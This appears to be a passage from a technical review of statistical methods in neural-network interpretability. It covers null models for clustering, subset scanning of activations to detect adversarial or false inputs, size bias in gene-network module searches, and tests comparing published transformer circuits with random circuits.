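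A stricter null model tests a narrower claim. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* adds a null model that preserves the connection pattern between cell classes, so any difference in the real network's behavior must depend on the wiring within those classes. In an MLP, a null model that preserved the connections between the proposed clusters could not provide evidence for those clusters, because every null network would have them too.

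Before relying on a strength-preserving null, a researcher should also check that a test against it can detect real clusters. Filan and colleagues built networks that could be used for this check. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After training on MNIST and pruning, these networks had a mean n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their full shuffles, and were as accurate as usual. If a test against a stricter null could not distinguish these networks from samples drawn from that null, its failure to find clusters in an ordinary network would be little evidence that the network has none.

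## Groups of anomalous neurons and scores that grow with group size

Subset scanning searches a network's activations instead of its weights. Researchers use it to decide whether an input is abnormal, such as a forged image or a false statement, and to find the neurons that respond to it abnormally. The scan returns whichever subset of a layer's neurons shows the most evidence of abnormality. The score it maximises tends to grow with the size of the subset, so the scan can return a high-scoring subset of hundreds of neurons even when the input is ordinary.

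### From activations to p-values

Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, scanned networks that transcribe speech. An attacker can alter a recording to create an adversarial example, which is 99.9% similar to the original but which the network transcribes as a sentence of the attacker's choice.

The scan starts from $M$ background inputs that the researcher takes to be normal. The network processes each of them, and the researcher records the activation of every neuron. The new input then gets a p-value at each neuron $j$:

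$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of background activations at least as high as the new one}}{M+1}$$

This is a Monte Carlo p-value with the background inputs as null draws. If seven of 800 background recordings activate a neuron at least as strongly as the new recording does, the neuron's p-value is 8/801, or about 0.01. If the new input is also normal, each p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An abnormal input should produce more low p-values than a normal one would.

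### The Berk-Jones score

The scan needs one number for the evidence in a whole set of neurons. For a set $S$ of $N$ neurons, let $N_\alpha$ be the number with a p-value below some level $\alpha$. About $\alpha N$ of them should fall below it by chance. The Berk-Jones score measures the excess:

$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha}\; N \times \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\frac{N_\alpha}{N},\, \alpha\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

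KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observed share equals $\alpha$ and grows as the share moves away from $\alpha$. The score is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that the p-values are uniform with the hypothesis that too many lie below $\alpha$. The scan tries many values of $\alpha$ so that it can detect either a few very low p-values or many moderately low ones.

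This works well for a set of neurons fixed in advance. If 20 of 100 neurons have p-values below 0.05, when five are expected by chance, the score at that level is 14. But the scan can leave out the other 80 neurons. The remaining 20 all have p-values below 0.05, so their divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3, and their score is 60. In a layer of 100 normal neurons, the five expected to fall below 0.05 by chance would score 15. That is slightly more than the 14 for the fixed set, which had four times the expected number of low p-values.

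### Why sorting makes the search fast

A layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{301}$ subsets, but the scan can find the best one exactly by sorting the neurons by p-value. At a given $\alpha$, adding a neuron with a p-value below $\alpha$ raises the score, and adding one above it lowers the score, so the best set contains exactly the neurons with p-values below $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ changes this set only when it passes another neuron's p-value. The scan therefore has to score only 1,000 sets: the neuron with the lowest p-value, the two neurons with the lowest p-values, and so on. The set of $k$ neurons with the lowest p-values has a score of $k \ln(1/p_{(k)})$, where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest p-value. As with the ranking of 144 attention heads, the search covers far more candidates than the number of scores it computes.

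Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, extended the scan to batches of images, some of them made by a generative network. This version chooses both a subset of images and a subset of neurons. It starts from random subsets, finds the best images for the current neurons, then finds the best neurons for those images. It repeats these two steps until the score stops rising. Each step sorts the images or neurons by their share of p-values below $\alpha$. The search can stop at a local maximum, so they restart it from several random positions. Any null search has to use the same number of restarts.

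### Scanning language models for false statements

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023), an early application to language models, tested whether a scan could pick out false sentences. The sentences were about cities, such as the true "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" and the false "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The background set contained only true sentences. Each of the ten test sets had 800 sentences, 10% of them false. The researchers scanned two models that are now old and small: BERT, with 768 neurons per layer, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, with 4,096.

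Instead of Berk-Jones, they used another score, Higher Criticism:

$$\frac{|N_\alpha - \alpha N|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

This score measures the excess of low p-values in standard deviations, and it tends to favour smaller sets. False sentences could push activations up or down, so one version of the method scanned for each direction and combined the sentences from both scans. The table shows its results. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were false, and recall is the share of false sentences that it flagged.

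| Model and layer | Sentences flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 69% | 9% | 61% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 70% | 7% | 47% |
| OPT, layer 20 | 13% | 45% | 61% |
| OPT, layer 24 | 8% | 69% | 42% |

Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 10% and a recall equal to the share flagged. The BERT results are no better than that, although the scan returned more than two thirds of the sentences each time. In OPT, the scan did better than random flagging. A supervised classifier, trained on 1,739 false sentences about other topics and a similar number of true ones, had higher recall than the scan, but its precision was 33% at layer 20 and 27% at layer 24. The 69% at layer 24 had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the ten test sets.

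These figures measure how accurately the scan selects sentences. Rateike and colleagues also hope to use the returned neurons to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune, but good precision on sentences doesn't show that those neurons are the right ones. A scan can identify a false sentence from 50 informative neurons and still return 300 uninformative ones with them.

### What the scan returns from noise

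The next numbers are calculated, not measured in a network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the input is normal, so the p-values are independent and uniform. The $k$-th lowest p-value is then about $k/1000$, and the best set of $k$ neurons scores about

$$k \ln\frac{1000}{k}$$

The ten lowest p-values score about 46, the 50 lowest about 150 and the 200 lowest about 322. The score is highest at $k = 1000/e$, where the scan returns about 368 neurons with a score of about 368. It then falls to about 306 for 600 neurons. The maximum score varies between normal inputs with a standard deviation of about 15, so it is reliably high.

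A cap on $\alpha$ limits the size of the set and in effect determines how many noise neurons it contains. If $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.05, the scan returns the 50 or so neurons with p-values below 0.05, and the score is near 150. Akinwande and colleagues set the cap at 0.5, which is above $1/e$ and so has no effect on uniform noise. The layer where their method worked best had 80 × 4,096 activations. If their p-values were uniform and independent, the best subset would contain about 120,500 activations.

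Higher Criticism instead gives smaller groups higher scores on noise. Among 1,000 neurons with uniformly distributed p-values, those with p-values below $\alpha$ score about $\sqrt{1000(1-\alpha)}$, which is highest at the lowest $\alpha$ allowed. Rateike and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. With those values, Higher Criticism would usually return the 50 or 100 neurons with the lowest p-values, which together score about 31, while Berk-Jones would return 350 to 400.

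The scan can still detect abnormal inputs, as long as the researcher also scans normal ones. In one experiment, Akinwande and colleagues used 800 clean recordings as background, then scanned 200 other clean recordings and 90 adversarial ones. They reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.973 in the best of four layers, and 0.982 in the same layer on a second dataset. Since the clean recordings went through the same search, the search inflated the scores of both groups.

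In another layer, however, the AUCs were 0.158 and 0.038. An AUC of 0.038 means that adversarial recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. The choice of layer is therefore also part of the search, although the agreement between the two datasets makes it unlikely that the best layer scored highest by chance.

Scanning real normal inputs also accounts for dependence between neurons, which random uniform p-values would not. Suppose each pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1 because some inputs excite the whole layer slightly. If this shared excitation is two standard deviations above average for an input, about 143 of 1,000 neurons would have p-values below 0.05 instead of 50, giving a score near 430. That score would look impossible under independent noise, where the capped score is about 150 with a standard deviation of 21, but about 2% of normal inputs would score at least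 that high.

### The same problem in gene networks

Biologists encountered this size bias when searching for groups of genes. They have a network whose nodes are genes or proteins and whose edges are known interactions. They also have a p-value for each gene, for example from a test of whether its activity differs between sick and healthy tissue. They look for a connected group of genes with low p-values. Ideker and colleagues published jActiveModules, a widely used algorithm for this search, in 2002.

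It converts each p-value to a z-value, the point on a standard normal distribution with that much probability above it, so a p-value of 0.025 becomes 1.96. A group of $k$ genes then scores

$$z_A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i \in A} z_i$$

Arias-Castro and colleagues also divide by the square root of the group's size. According to *A multi-objective genetic algorithm to find active modules in multiplex biological networks*, the search starts from about half the nodes and uses simulated annealing to add or remove one node at a time.

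A correction follows, which *Active module identification in intracellular networks using a memetic algorithm* describes. The researcher draws many random sets of $k$ genes from the same network, computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of their scores, and uses the corrected score

$$s_A = \frac{z_A - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

If the genes have an average z-value of 0.5, a random set of 100 genes scores 5 on average and a random set of 400 scores 10. Without the correction, large groups would therefore tend to score higher just because they are large. The correction puts random sets of every size on the same scale.

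However, the search returns the best set, not a random one, and there are many more sets to choose from at larger sizes, as in the example with 144 heads. *NetMix* (Reyna, Chitra and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 analysis by Nikolayeva and colleagues, who traced the large outputs of many such tools to this.

The table shows the effect, calculated for 1,000 independent noise values when any set is allowed. Requiring the set to be connected would lower the scores.

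| Size of set | Average score of a random set | Best score before correction | Best score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| 270 | 0 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| 500 | 0 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| 730 | 0 | 12.2 | 23.5 |

The correction increases the number of nodes the search returns from about 270, with a score of about 20, to 500. It makes the bias worse here because large random sets drawn from the same 1,000 genes overlap so much that their scores hardly vary. Dividing by that small standard deviation raises the scores of large sets.

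*Integrative network analysis highlights biological processes underlying GLP-1 stimulated insulin secretion* shows the practical result of scores that grow with group size. Its best jActiveModules group had 179 genes, too many to examine by hand, so the researchers ran the algorithm again inside that group to find smaller ones. They mention that a score above 3 is generally considered significant, but among 1,000 independent noise genes, there is a 74% chance that at least one gene alone scores above 3. The researchers also compared their scores with those from ten sets of shuffled gene values. This is the right kind of comparison, but ten draws can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

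### Why the highest-scoring set is too large

Adding a node with value $x$ to a set of $k$ nodes with sum $T$ changes the score from $T/\sqrt{k}$ to $(T+x)/\sqrt{k+1}$. For all but very small sets, the score rises whenever $x$ is more than half the set's average. A search that has found a strong group therefore keeps adding nodes that are only a little more than half as strong as the group's average. In pure noise, the search stops when the average is 1.22 and the weakest member is at 0.61, so it includes 27% of the nodes.

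The same thing happens when there is a real signal. Suppose a network has 10,000 nodes, of which 500 have z-values with a mean of 3 and the other 9,500 are noise. The true group of 500 scores about 67, but if the search may choose any set, the best one has about 2,250 nodes and scores about 85. It contains 491 of the 500 true members and about 1,760 noise nodes, so 78% of it is noise. With a mean of 5 instead of 3, the best set would have only about 600 nodes, because the cutoff for including a node, half the set's average z-value, would be high enough to exclude most of the noise.

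Reyna and colleagues found a similar error with jActiveModules itself. They placed a group of 500 altered nodes in a network of 10,000, and the algorithm returned 2,505 nodes.

They also identified the statistical reason. Suppose the values are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\mu > 0$ inside the altered group and 0 outside it. For a given set, the most likely $\mu$ is the set's average, and the log-likelihood then exceeds that of pure noise by $T^2/(2k)$, which is half the square of the jActiveModules score. The algorithm therefore searches for the maximum likelihood estimate of the group. Maximum likelihood often gives good estimates, but it fails here.

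Chitra, Ding and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying and Reducing Bias in Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured Anomalies* that the bias in the estimated share of altered nodes depends on how many candidate sets contain the true group. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the bias disappears as the data grow if this number grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of nodes. Runs of consecutive positions meet this condition, since a line of 1,000 positions has only 500,500 of them. They also prove that if any subset is allowed, a bias remains however strong the signal is. Connected groups in a network usually fall between these cases. For these, they conjecture that the bias persists whenever exponentially many connected groups contain the true one, and their simulations support this.

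Subset scanning of a layer can select any subset of its neurons, so it falls under the worst case. A search over runs of adjacent layers would not have this problem.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix the group size in advance, as the search for the top 100 visual heads did, so that sets of different sizes are never compared. In the example with 10,000 nodes, taking the 500 highest values recovers 386 of the 500 true members, along with 114 noise nodes. But a researcher rarely knows the right size. Fixing it at 1,000 would include about 461 true members and 539 noise nodes.

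A size penalty lets the size of a set vary but lowers the score more for larger sets. *A Network Object Method to Uncover Hidden Disorder-Related Brain Connectome* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2016) searches for groups of brain connections that differ between patients and healthy people. Its objective divides each group's total evidence by the number of connections raised to a power $\lambda_0$ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the average, and 1/2 gives the same form as the jActiveModules score.

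Applied to z-values, such a penalty changes the rule for adding a node, which must now exceed $\lambda_0$ times the set's average. On 1,000 noise values, the best set has about 270 nodes at $\lambda_0 = 0.5$, about 85 at 0.75, about three at 0.9 and a single node at 1. The penalty doesn't remove the preferred size. It lets the researcher choose it, just as a cap on $\alpha$ does. (Density scores for graphs have the same difficulty at both ends.)

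Calibration measures the scores that noise produces at each group size and uses them in place of the researcher's choice. In *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) began by scoring pure noise on four types of graph. Even when sets had to be connected, the expected Berk-Jones score of the highest-scoring set ranged from 131.7 on one type of random graph with 1,000 nodes to 2,677 on a real network with 21,363. On all four, the highest-scoring set was found at the highest $\alpha$ tried and included nearly every node with a p-value below it.

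They then changed what the score compares. The ordinary Berk-Jones score compares the share of low p-values in a set with $\alpha$, the share expected in a random set. The calibrated score compares it with

$$\alpha'(N,\alpha) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|S|=N} N_\alpha(S)\right]}{N}$$

which is the share expected in the best connected set of $N$ nodes when there is no signal. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues draw new uniform p-values for every node 200 times and rerun the search on each draw, for every size and every $\alpha$.

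Suppose 80 of a layer's 1,000 neurons have p-values below 0.05, where 50 would be expected by chance, and the search can choose any subset. The ordinary score of those 80 is about 240. In a layer of noise, the best set of 80 would contain about 50 low p-values, so $\alpha'$ is 50/80 and the calibrated score is $80 \ln(80/50)$, or about 38. The calibrated score measures only the excess over what the search would find in noise. For a real network, the draws should come from normal inputs, because independent uniform p-values don't reflect the correlation between neurons.

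A mixture model estimates the size before any search. Reyna and colleagues fit the values of all the nodes, without looking at the network, to a mixture of two normal distributions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,N(0,1) + \alpha\,N(\mu,1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the proportion of altered nodes, not a significance level, and $\mu$ is their mean. The search no longer determines the group's size, so it can't inflate that size by adding nodes that look anomalous by chance. Chitra and colleagues prove that the bias of an estimator based on this idea vanishes as the data grow, whatever the family of candidate sets. The fitted model also gives each node a probability of belonging to the altered part. However, the proof assumes normally distributed values with equal variance. P-values from a network's activations may not fit that assumption, especially where neurons are correlated.

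The table compares these methods on the example with 10,000 nodes and 500 true members, assuming the mixture model has estimated its two parameters correctly. The calibrated score at each size is the best real score minus the best noise score, a simpler correction than Wang and colleagues' but with the same purpose.

| Method | Nodes returned | True members among them |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum divided by $\sqrt{k}$ | 2,250 | 491 |
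| Size penalty with $\lambda_0 = 0.75$ | 360 | 322 |
| Calibration at each size | 550 | 400 |
| Size fixed at 500 | 500 | 386 |
| Mixture model, nodes with probability above 1/2 | 411 | 349 |

The calibrated score is nearly flat between about 450 and 700 nodes, so on real data the highest-scoring size would vary within that range. The penalty does well here partly because 0.75 happens to suit this signal strength.

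### A valid p-value for the wrong set

A permutation test of the maximum, or any other repeated-search null, is valid even when the score is biased, because it runs the same search on noise. In the same example, the best set in 10,000 pure noise values would score about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and only 5% of noise searches would exceed 65. The observed score of 85 is therefore highly significant, which is correct because the data contain a real signal, but 78% of the nodes in the set with that score are noise.

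Chitra and colleagues distinguish detecting whether any altered group exists from estimating which nodes belong to it. The maximum score can be used to test whether a group exists, and for many families of candidate sets this test is close to the best possible. The set with the maximum score is only an estimate of the altered group, so even when the test rejects the null hypothesis that every node is noise, most of the nodes in that set may still be noise.

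The source of the null draws still matters for detection. As with the 144 heads, shuffling the values among neurons can't test a scan over all subsets. A researcher can instead run the full scan on normal inputs that are not in the background set and compare the best scores. Shuffling does work for structured families such as runs of consecutive positions, and for these Arias-Castro and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation because it replaces the values with their ranks. Its null distribution depends only on the number of values, so one calibration works for every dataset of that size. When the data are normally distributed and the groups are not too small, the rank test needs a signal only 1.023 times as strong as the test on the original values does.

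Chen and colleagues' simulations show that a test can reliably detect an altered group and still misidentify some of its connections. They simulated 100 brain regions, altered all 190 connections within a group of 20, and tested the best group found by shuffling the labels of patients and controls and rerunning the search. In simulations with no altered group, the test gave a false positive 1.2% of the time. With 30 patients and 30 controls, it detected the real group in every simulation, but the reported connections included, on average, between 9 and 12 that were not altered, depending on the noise level. This number varied widely between simulations. Doubling the number of people reduced the average to between 2 and 8.

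Their study of schizophrenia shows the same uncertainty in real data. In 70 patients and 70 controls, they found a group of 15 brain regions with 60 connections, significant at $p < 0.001$. A separate search on 30 other patients and 30 other controls found a group that contained all 15 regions, which is good evidence that the first finding of a difference in that part of the brain was not noise. However, the second group had 21 regions with every pair connected, for a total of 210 connections, 3.5 times as many as in the first group.

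Interpreting the neurons in a returned set can't show which of them belong there. Biologists often check a group of genes by looking for Gene Ontology terms, standard labels for gene functions, that are unusually common in it. In *DOMINO*, Levi, Elkon and Shamir (2021) tested six popular search methods and found that terms unusually common in groups from real data were often also unusually common in groups from randomly permuted data. A set of neurons that seem to share a meaning likewise needs to be compared with sets that the scan returns from normal inputs.

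## Six published transformer circuits compared with random circuits

The main evidence for a circuit is usually its faithfulness. One of the best-known circuits, published in 2023, had a reported faithfulness score of 0.2, but Shi and colleagues objected that the significance of such a score is unclear without a reference point. In 2024 they provided one by comparing published circuits with random circuits from the same networks. They also tested whether six circuits had the properties of an ideal circuit, which would reproduce the network's behaviour and contain everything the task needs and nothing else.

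### The six circuits

Two of the six circuits are synthetic and come from transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. Researchers therefore know in advance which parts carry out the computation. One program reverses a sequence of tokens, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x".

Researchers had found the other four in trained networks:

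- **Induction** continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley". The network has two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
- **Greater-than** is the task of completing a year with a later one, as in the earlier example of the war that began in 1973.
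- **Docstring** predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The network has four layers and no MLP blocks.

The IOI and greater-than circuits are both in GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues set ablated activations to zero for the induction circuit. For the other three, they used token replacement, which takes the activations from a related prompt.

### The five tests

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution |
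|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full network on 40% to 60% of inputs | Binomial, at the edge of that range |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The same scores, shuffled among inputs |
| Minimality | Removing an edge changes the output more than removing over 90% of irrelevant edges would | Edges added to the circuit at random |
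| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Random circuits from the complement or the whole network |

The equivalence test takes the fraction of inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the full network, and its statistic is how far that fraction is from one half. Because the test ignores the size of the score differences, a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the network fails, while one that scores much higher on half the inputs and much lower on the other half passes.

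The independence test removes the circuit and compares the scores of the remaining network, called the complement, with those of the full network. If the circuit contained everything the network uses for the task, the complement's scores should be independent of the full network's. The test measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. Shi and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the full network's scores among the inputs and recompute the HSIC after each shuffle.

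For minimality, they measure the average absolute change in score when they remove edge $e$ from circuit $C$:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x),y) - s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|$$

Here $s$ is the score on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. To judge how small a change is negligible, they need edges that don't matter. The test is meant to find such edges, so none are known in advance, and they create some by adding a random path from input to output. They then remove one of the new edges from this "inflated" circuit and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than, and 1,000 times for the other circuits. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it causes a larger change than removing an added edge in significantly fewer than 90% of cases, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of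 edges tested.

### The binomial test

Sufficiency and partial necessity both compare the candidate with 100 random circuits. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; \Pr\big(F(M,C^*) < F(M,C^r)\big) < 0.9$$

where $F$ is the distance between a circuit's behaviour and that of the full network $M$, $C^*$ is the candidate and $C^r$ is a random circuit. The candidate wins a comparison if its distance is smaller. At the boundary of the null hypothesis it wins each comparison with probability 0.9, so the number of wins $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

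$$\Pr(X \ge 96) = \sum_{k=96}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{100-k} \approx 0.024$$

The probability of at least 95 wins is 0.058, just above the 0.05 level. The candidate therefore needs at least 96 wins out of 100.

With 100 random circuits, a Monte Carlo p-value has the same cutoff of 96 wins, because four random circuits are then at least as good as the candidate, and 5/101 is just below 0.05. The cutoffs differ when more circuits are drawn. With 10,000 random circuits, about 9,050 wins would pass the binomial test, but the Monte Carlo p-value would be 0.095. The binomial test supports the claim that the candidate ranks above the 90th percentile, and a circuit drawn at random has nearly a 10% chance of ranking that high.

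### Random walks from input to output

A random set of edges may not connect the input to the output, which would make it a very weak baseline. Shi and colleagues avoid this by building random circuits from complete paths. They start with an empty circuit, then repeatedly take a random walk from the input to the output and add all of its edges, until the circuit has at least $k$ edges.

This method chooses some edges more often than others. If each step of the walk is equally likely to move to any later node, a walk in GPT-2 small visits a given head in the last layer with probability 1/14 and one in the first layer with probability 1/157, so the last-layer head appears 11 times as often. Under the same assumption, in circuits that contain 90% of the network's edges, about two thirds of the missing edges would start in the first two layers, which have 31% of the edges. If a task depends on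 early heads, these random circuits are easier to beat than sets of edges drawn uniformly.

### Results

In the caption of their main results table, Shi and colleagues write that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis, but their appendix shows the opposite. A tick means that the circuit passed, and in these three tests a circuit passes when the null hypothesis is not rejected. For the independence test, the appendix counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass, and the induction circuit has a tick with a p-value of 0.669, while the IOI circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.01.

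| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality | Beats random circuits up to this share of the network | Worse to remove than random circuits from the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass by design | pass (1.000) | pass | – | – |
| Induction | fail (0.03) | pass (0.669) | pass | 30% | yes |
| IOI | fail (0.24) | fail (0.01) | fail | 90% | yes |
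| Greater-than | fail (0.07) | fail (0.000) | fail | 90% | yes |
| Docstring | fail (0.10) | fail (0.01) | unclear | 30% | no |

The equivalence test can't be run on the Tracr circuits because they perform exactly as well as the full network. A circuit that ties with the network on every input never outperforms it, so the formula would reject a perfect copy. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. Shi and colleagues say in their main text that it does, but in their appendix they list only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and report that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the added ones.

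The p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit lacks the correction that Phipson and Smyth recommend, but applying it would hardly change the conclusion unless the number of shuffles was very small.

### When passing means failing to reject

A circuit can pass the equivalence or independence test because the sample is too small to reveal a difference. With 40 inputs, for example, the equivalence test rejects only if the circuit outperforms the network on at most 10 or at least 30 of them. A circuit that would outperform the network on 30% of all inputs, well outside the tolerated range, would still pass 69% of the time.

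Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this kind of error. It affects the induction circuit's pass on independence, but not the equivalence results, since all four circuits from trained networks failed that test. The induction circuit's HSIC is 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed independence. HSIC values from different tasks aren't directly comparable, so the induction circuit may still capture more of its task than the others. To check for this kind of error, a researcher could leave known parts of a Tracr circuit out of the candidate and measure how often the test detects the omission.

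A correct circuit can still fail the independence test if the network has a second route to the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of edges with little overlap contribute nearly the same amount to the output, both can preserve the network's accuracy. The proof relies on a linear approximation and assumes that two such sets exist. If they do, removing either one leaves the other working.

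### Larger circuits are usually more faithful

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the entire network is a trivial sufficient circuit. Random circuits must therefore become perfectly faithful when they include the whole network, however little they resemble the candidate circuit. A comparison with random circuits is meaningful only if it states their size.

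Shi and colleagues varied the size of the random circuits and found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges. The figure for the induction and docstring circuits was 30%. The higher figure is not necessarily stronger evidence, because both depend on how many edges each circuit has. Suppose every edge of a circuit is essential and a random circuit includes each of the network's edges with probability 0.9. A circuit of five edges would be complete in 59% of the random circuits, and one of 100 edges in about 0.003%. Any such circuit with at least 22 edges would beat more than 90% of these random circuits, because they would lack at least one edge it needs.

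Shi and colleagues also check whether a random circuit matches the candidate's faithfulness only when it contains the whole candidate, as it should if the candidate is the only part of the network that matters. They plot the probability of matching and the probability of containing the candidate against size, and find that the curves roughly agree. The induction and docstring circuits do about equally well against random circuits, but random circuits contain one more often than the other. They take this as a sign that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

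Results from a benchmark also suggest that random circuits stay poor until they are nearly complete. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids choosing a single size. It measures faithfulness $f$ at several sizes, where 1 means that the circuit performs exactly like the network, and approximates

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. A lower CMD is better. If faithfulness grew in a straight line from 0 to 1, the CMD would be 0.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists scores of 0.74 or 0.75 for random circuits in Llama 3.1, which suggests that they recover little of the behaviour over most of the range. Beating random circuits of the candidate's own size, often a small fraction of the network, is therefore a low bar.

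### How to count the size of a circuit

Matching circuits by size requires a unit of size, and the results can differ greatly between units. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the graph that many researchers use. That graph has separate edges into each head for its query, key and value, the three vectors from which a head computes its attention and output. Counting one edge per pair of nodes would give 11,611.

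Some researchers count nodes instead, and when they run a circuit they keep every outgoing edge of each node in it. A circuit with a single edge from a first-layer head in GPT-2 small would then keep 409 edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five small language models on a copying task and found that keeping all the outgoing edges raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges the search had selected. If a researcher kept all the outgoing edges for the candidate but not for the random circuits, the candidate would score higher even if its edges were no better than random ones.

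MIB uses a weighted count to put methods that select nodes, edges or single neurons on the same scale. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that a whole node counts as much as all its outgoing edges, and a single neuron counts as the corresponding fraction of its node.

A circuit's size also depends on the faithfulness threshold the researcher chooses. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinarily trained network with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. For IOI, both needed the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary network needed substantially more than the other at 90% and 95%. For greater-than at 95%, the ordinary network needed 8,000 edges and the other needed 2,000. The choice of threshold therefore also affects the size of any random control matched to the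 circuit's size.

### Removing the circuit and removing everything

In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the complement. This comparison is easier to pass because the complement contains none of the candidate's edges. When Shi and colleagues drew random circuits from the whole network instead, removing the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage than removing the random ones.

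They then made the random circuits larger, expecting that removing enough of the network would do more damage than removing the candidate circuit. For IOI and greater-than, this never happened, and even removing the entire network had less effect than removing the candidate.

This happened only with token replacement. Under that method, removing the entire network means replacing every activation with its value from the related prompt, so the output is the network's normal output for that prompt. For IOI, the related prompt has different names, such as Sarah and Jamie, so "Mary" and "John" should be about equally likely and the score should be near zero. Removing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. If the mixture makes "John" more likely than "Mary", the score becomes negative, which is further from the normal positive score than zero is.

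Shi and colleagues suggest a different explanation for part of the pattern. If every edge in the circuit is essential, removing a random circuit that contains some of those edges does similar damage. That could explain equal damage, but not why removing everything does less. When they set the activations to zero instead, the candidate's relative effect declined steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality, especially with token replacement, because dataset artefacts affect the measurement.

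### Edges that a circuit doesn't need

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from each circuit in order, starting with those whose individual removal changed the score least. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit did so after losing about 20%. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not change steadily as more edges were removed, partly because its negative mover heads make the correct answer less likely.

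These results support the verdict that neither circuit is minimal, but the formal test is stricter for them than for the others. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, so that the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0005. With 10,000 added edges for comparison, as for the IOI circuit, an edge counts as unnecessary unless it matters more than about 89% of them. With 1,000, as for the docstring circuit, the cutoff is about 87%.

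The test also assumes that the random paths don't matter. If the published circuit is incomplete, some random paths will contain useful edges that its discoverers missed. Removing those edges has a large effect, so the circuit's own edges must have a larger effect to pass the test.

In the docstring network, the effects of the added edges are all close to zero, so an edge can have a larger effect than nearly all of them and still contribute almost nothing. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) instead uses a fixed threshold, counting a circuit as minimal if removing any component lowers performance by at least a set amount. This rules out negligible effects, but the researcher has to choose the amount. The test with added edges derives its threshold from the network, and reporting each edge's effect size with the test result would show which significant edges are too weak to matter.

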